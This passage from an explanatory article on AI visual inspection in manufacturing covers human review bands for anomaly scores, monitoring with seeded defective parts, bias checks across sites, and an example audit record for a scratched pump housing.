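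### Choosing which parts go to people

The repeatability test gives a starting point for the "undecided" band. With a threshold of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a band of two standard deviations on each side runs from 1.6 to 2.4. The system passes parts below the band, rejects those above it, and sends the rest to an inspector.

Suppose that of 1,000 defective parts, 4 score below 1.6, 60 fall in the band and 936 score above it. If inspectors release 3 of the 60 by mistake, 7 defective parts escape, or 0.7%. If there were instead a single threshold of 2, and half of the 60 scored below it, 34 would escape, or 3.4%. But checking the parts in the band takes time. If 200 of the 10,000 parts made each day fall in the band, and each check takes 30 seconds, an inspector spends 100 minutes a day on them.

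The band does not catch the four defective parts that score below it. An anomaly score does not measure confidence, so a part whose defect the detector cannot register looks like a clear pass. The system should also send a part to a person, regardless of its score, when the photograph falls outside the approved use, for instance because it is too dark or shows a different product.

If a plant sends parts to people for review, it has to test those people too. Under draft Annex 22, a plant can test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the decision, but it must then monitor the operator's training and consistency. In Pharmaceutical Online, the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari calls this monitoring the harder part, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. Seeded errors are one way to measure that consistency.

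### Monitoring after release

Plants often check a random sample of passed parts, but this finds escapes very slowly. If one part in 200 is defective and the detector misses 1% of those, one part in 20,000 is an escape. An inspector who rechecks 100 passed parts a day will find one about every 200 days. Even if the detector's miss rate rose to 26%, as it did for D2Neighbors, the inspector would take about eight days on average to find the first escape.

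Running known defective parts through the station gives a much faster warning. If the plant runs 30 of them every morning, the detector should miss almost none at an escape rate of 1%, but about eight at 26%. The set should include parts with faint defects, which a detector usually misses first. The plant has to put real parts in front of the real camera, because stored photographs would reveal a change in the software but not a failing lamp. Staff must mark these parts clearly and count them back in afterwards.

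Some errors are visible only when many decisions are compared. Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool read reports of production problems and proposed a risk level for each. Quality staff approved every proposal because each looked reasonable on its own. A later comparison by site showed that one site's problems never ranked above medium, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it gave lower ratings to reports without words like "sterile". The site with the low ratings did packaging. An inspection department can check for similar errors by plotting the flag rate for each camera, shift, supplier and product variant.

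After a deliberate change, such as a new lens, threshold, model version or supplier, the plant should normally retest the detector before production resumes.

### A record for one part

For single parts, the audit depends on what the system stored at the time. The invented record below, for the scratched pump housing, has separate fields for the detector's output, the software's description and the inspector's finding.

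| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Pump housing, serial number 20417, clamp 3, 10:52 |
| Image | Camera 2, original file, stored unedited |
| Score and threshold | 5.0 and 2.0 |
| Model version | PatchCore 1.4, memory bank of 12 October |
| Location | Sealing face, upper left |
| Source of location | The patch whose distance became the score |
| Stated reason | "Scratch across the sealing face" |
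| Source of reason | Vision-language model, version 2.1; received the photograph and heat map after scoring; no influence on the score |
| Inspector's finding | Scratch, 12 mm long, 0.08 mm deep by gauge; drawing allows none |
| Disposition | Face milled by 0.15 mm, rechecked, within limits, released by the shift's quality engineer |

The software can fill in the two source fields automatically. Without them, a later reader would probably take "scratch across the sealing face" for the detector's own reason, when it is a second model's description of the photograph. If a detector outputs only a score, the location and stated reason should stay blank, and the inspector should not fill them in.

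Separate fields also let the plant count disagreements between the stated reason and the inspector's finding. If the stated reason is "scratch" in 400 records and the inspector found a hair or dried coolant in 90 of them, the plant knows how often that description is wrong on its own parts. In a medicines plant, the safest choice under the current draft would be to replace the language model's sentence with fixed text such as "anomaly, sealing face, upper left" and let the inspector name the defect.
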